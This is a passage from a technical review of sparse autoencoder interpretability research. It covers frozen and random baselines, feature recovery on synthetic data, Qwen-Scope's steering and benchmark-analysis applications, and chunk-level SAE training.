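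The baselines are also only partly random, despite their names. The frozen decoder in the table draws its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations, so they reflect some of the data's structure before training. The encoder is still trained and can learn when each latent should fire, which is all that probing and automated interpretability depend on.

The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can have the form

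$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where training can choose any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $r$. The latent then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have one below 0.02. If ten latents with different random starts all choose the same $u$ and fire equally, their random parts largely cancel, and the sum has a cosine similarity of about 0.92 with $u$. So a group of soft-frozen latents can represent a feature accurately even though no single one does.

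Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent. That is correct for an exact match, but it doesn't rule out partial matches like these, which may be enough in RAVEL because it can swap many latents at once. The result for their strictest version is harder to explain this way. With a minimum cosine similarity of 0.95, a latent can have a similarity of at most about 0.31 with a new direction, yet the RAVEL score was 0.681, compared with 0.720 for the trained SAE.

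The experiment therefore gives good evidence that these tests are weak, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Probing is easy to pass partly because it picks the best of 73,728 latents, some of which will fit a concept by luck. The team recommends that anyone presenting a new SAE design train the three baselines beside it and report the gap on each test.

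A related control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* extends SAEBench's single comparison to Pythia models of many sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, SAEs for the randomised models scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction to SAEs for the trained models.

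The language model's own neurons would make another useful baseline, since they need no extra training. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues in which SAE latents were more monosemantic than single neurons, meaning that each responded more consistently to one concept. This supports the original reason for training SAEs. Given the results from the frozen baselines, though, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from learned directions and how much from having many more units that each fire rarely.

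### Whether the recipe causes poor recovery

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were active at a time, and the SAEs had the correct width and L0. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, although all three designs explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

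This result favors TopK, but the data has far more active features per dimension than a language model's activations appear to have. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, a detector for an absent feature picks up interference of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. For Llama 3.1 8B, 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions would give 0.11. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions came as close to the trained SAE as the other designs' frozen versions did.

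The ranking of designs depends on training settings too. Korznikov and colleagues again found TopK best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial-data benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. With $K = 100$, TopK's latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.825 with the true features, compared with 0.375 for Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best on the same benchmark. The teams' choices of width, sparsity and optimisation settings must account for much of this disagreement, so poor recovery in one experiment doesn't establish a limit on a whole design, let alone on all SAEs.

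On the real activations, a JumpReLU SAE's explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random initial values. Stopping when reconstruction levelled off would therefore produce a dictionary whose directions were still largely random. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that reconstruction settles long before individual latents do.

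### Uses that start without a labelled concept

Probes, difference in means and LoRA all need someone to name a concept and collect examples of it, whereas an SAE doesn't. AxBench acknowledges this difference. A researcher could also combine the two approaches by using an SAE to notice an unexpected concept, then collecting examples and training a probe to track it.

Qwen-Scope's Chinese-text latent illustrates the first step. The Qwen Team began with a bad answer, ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on it, and found one for Chinese text near the top. The fault was visible in the answer, so a person could have named the concept without an SAE. The procedure would be more useful for a fault with no obvious cause, because it reduces an activation of thousands of numbers to a list of 50 or 100 latents that a person can read.

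Such a list gives a researcher hypotheses to test. If a researcher tests which of 131,072 latents fire more often in one set of answers than in another, about 1,300 would pass by chance at a 1% significance level even if the sets did not differ. The researcher therefore has to check any promising latent on new data and, if possible, by changing its value in the model. The lack of a latent for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, because of absorption and because a second training run might have found such a latent.

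Exploratory work still needs a baseline. Kantamneni et al. found that simple methods could expose the same spurious correlations and bad labels as their SAE probes. But a researcher who already knows the flaw can easily think of a simple test that would have caught it. A fair comparison would give one group of researchers an SAE and another only simpler tools, and see which finds more flaws that neither knew about beforehand.

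### Qwen-Scope's applications

*Qwen-Scope* is the most extensive attempt by a suite's own builders to use their SAEs, but it doesn't compare its two steering examples with a baseline. In one example, the team suppressed the Chinese-text latent. In the other, they activated a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical literary style. A user could request either result in a prompt, and prompting steered better than every other method in AxBench. The examples still show that the latents affect the model's output as their labels suggest.

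For targeted steering, the team recommends comparing latents on examples with and without the desired property. The same examples are enough to calculate a difference in means, which scored 0.239 for steering in AxBench, compared with 0.157 for SAE latents chosen with labelled examples. An SAE latent may still be easier to understand, because a difference in means picks up every difference between the two sets, including accidents of data collection.

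The team also uses latents to judge benchmarks. Finding out directly whether a small part of a benchmark ranks models in the same order as the whole means running many models on every question. The SAE method runs one model and collects the latents that are active at the end of each question. If $F(x_i)$ is the set for question $i$, the benchmark's footprint is

$$F(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i).$$

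A benchmark is redundant by this measure if a few questions already activate most of its footprint, and two benchmarks are similar if their footprints overlap. The team gives the example of two school problems that need the same calculation, one about the percentage of blue spools of thread and the other about the percentage of red socks. This use requires no labelled concepts, and researchers can check the results independently against the models' actual rankings. An obvious simpler method is to compare the questions' ordinary activations or text embeddings, without an SAE.

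Its other applications concern data and training. The team finds latents that fire on toxic text and uses them in a rule-based classifier. It also tests whether latents found in English work in other languages. It uses descriptions of safety-related latents to decide what new training examples to write. During fine-tuning, it penalizes latents for the wrong language to stop the model from switching languages mid-answer.

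These applications need different baselines. Labelled examples are available for toxicity detection, so the SAE should be compared with a linear probe on the same activations. The language penalty should be compared with the same penalty on a difference-in-means direction. Writing new examples from latent descriptions is the use that best suits an SAE, because the descriptions can reveal cases that nobody had thought to include, but random prompts or a language model's own list of missing topics could also turn up some of these cases.

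### Changing what the SAE has to predict

The suites in this comparison all train on one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this makes SAEs too sensitive to wording. For example, a latent for backtracking in a chain of reasoning may only detect the word "wait". It would then fire on "Please wait by the entrance" and miss a sentence that changes approach without using the word.

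The SAEs were trained on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. One version reconstructs that average, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. Neighbouring chunks may both be about a volcano but share few words, so learning the subject helps the second version make its prediction. All the SAEs used layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B, 65,536 latents, an L0 of 128 and the same billion tokens of text.

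The team drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept that no simple rule about wording could explain. In the SAE that reconstructs chunks, 34.8% of latents were high-level, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. After the team removed verbal cues such as "wait", the chunk SAE still detected 66% of backtracking, while the token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. The version that predicts a neighbour was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. The right passage was among its top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

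These gains are over other SAEs, so a linear probe might detect backtracking even better. But they show that some weaknesses of the released dictionaries come from the training target, which the builders of every suite could have chosen differently. The change also makes SAEs less suited to tracing circuits, because Wang and colleagues give each chunk a single set of active latents, and a researcher who traces circuits needs to know what happened at each token.
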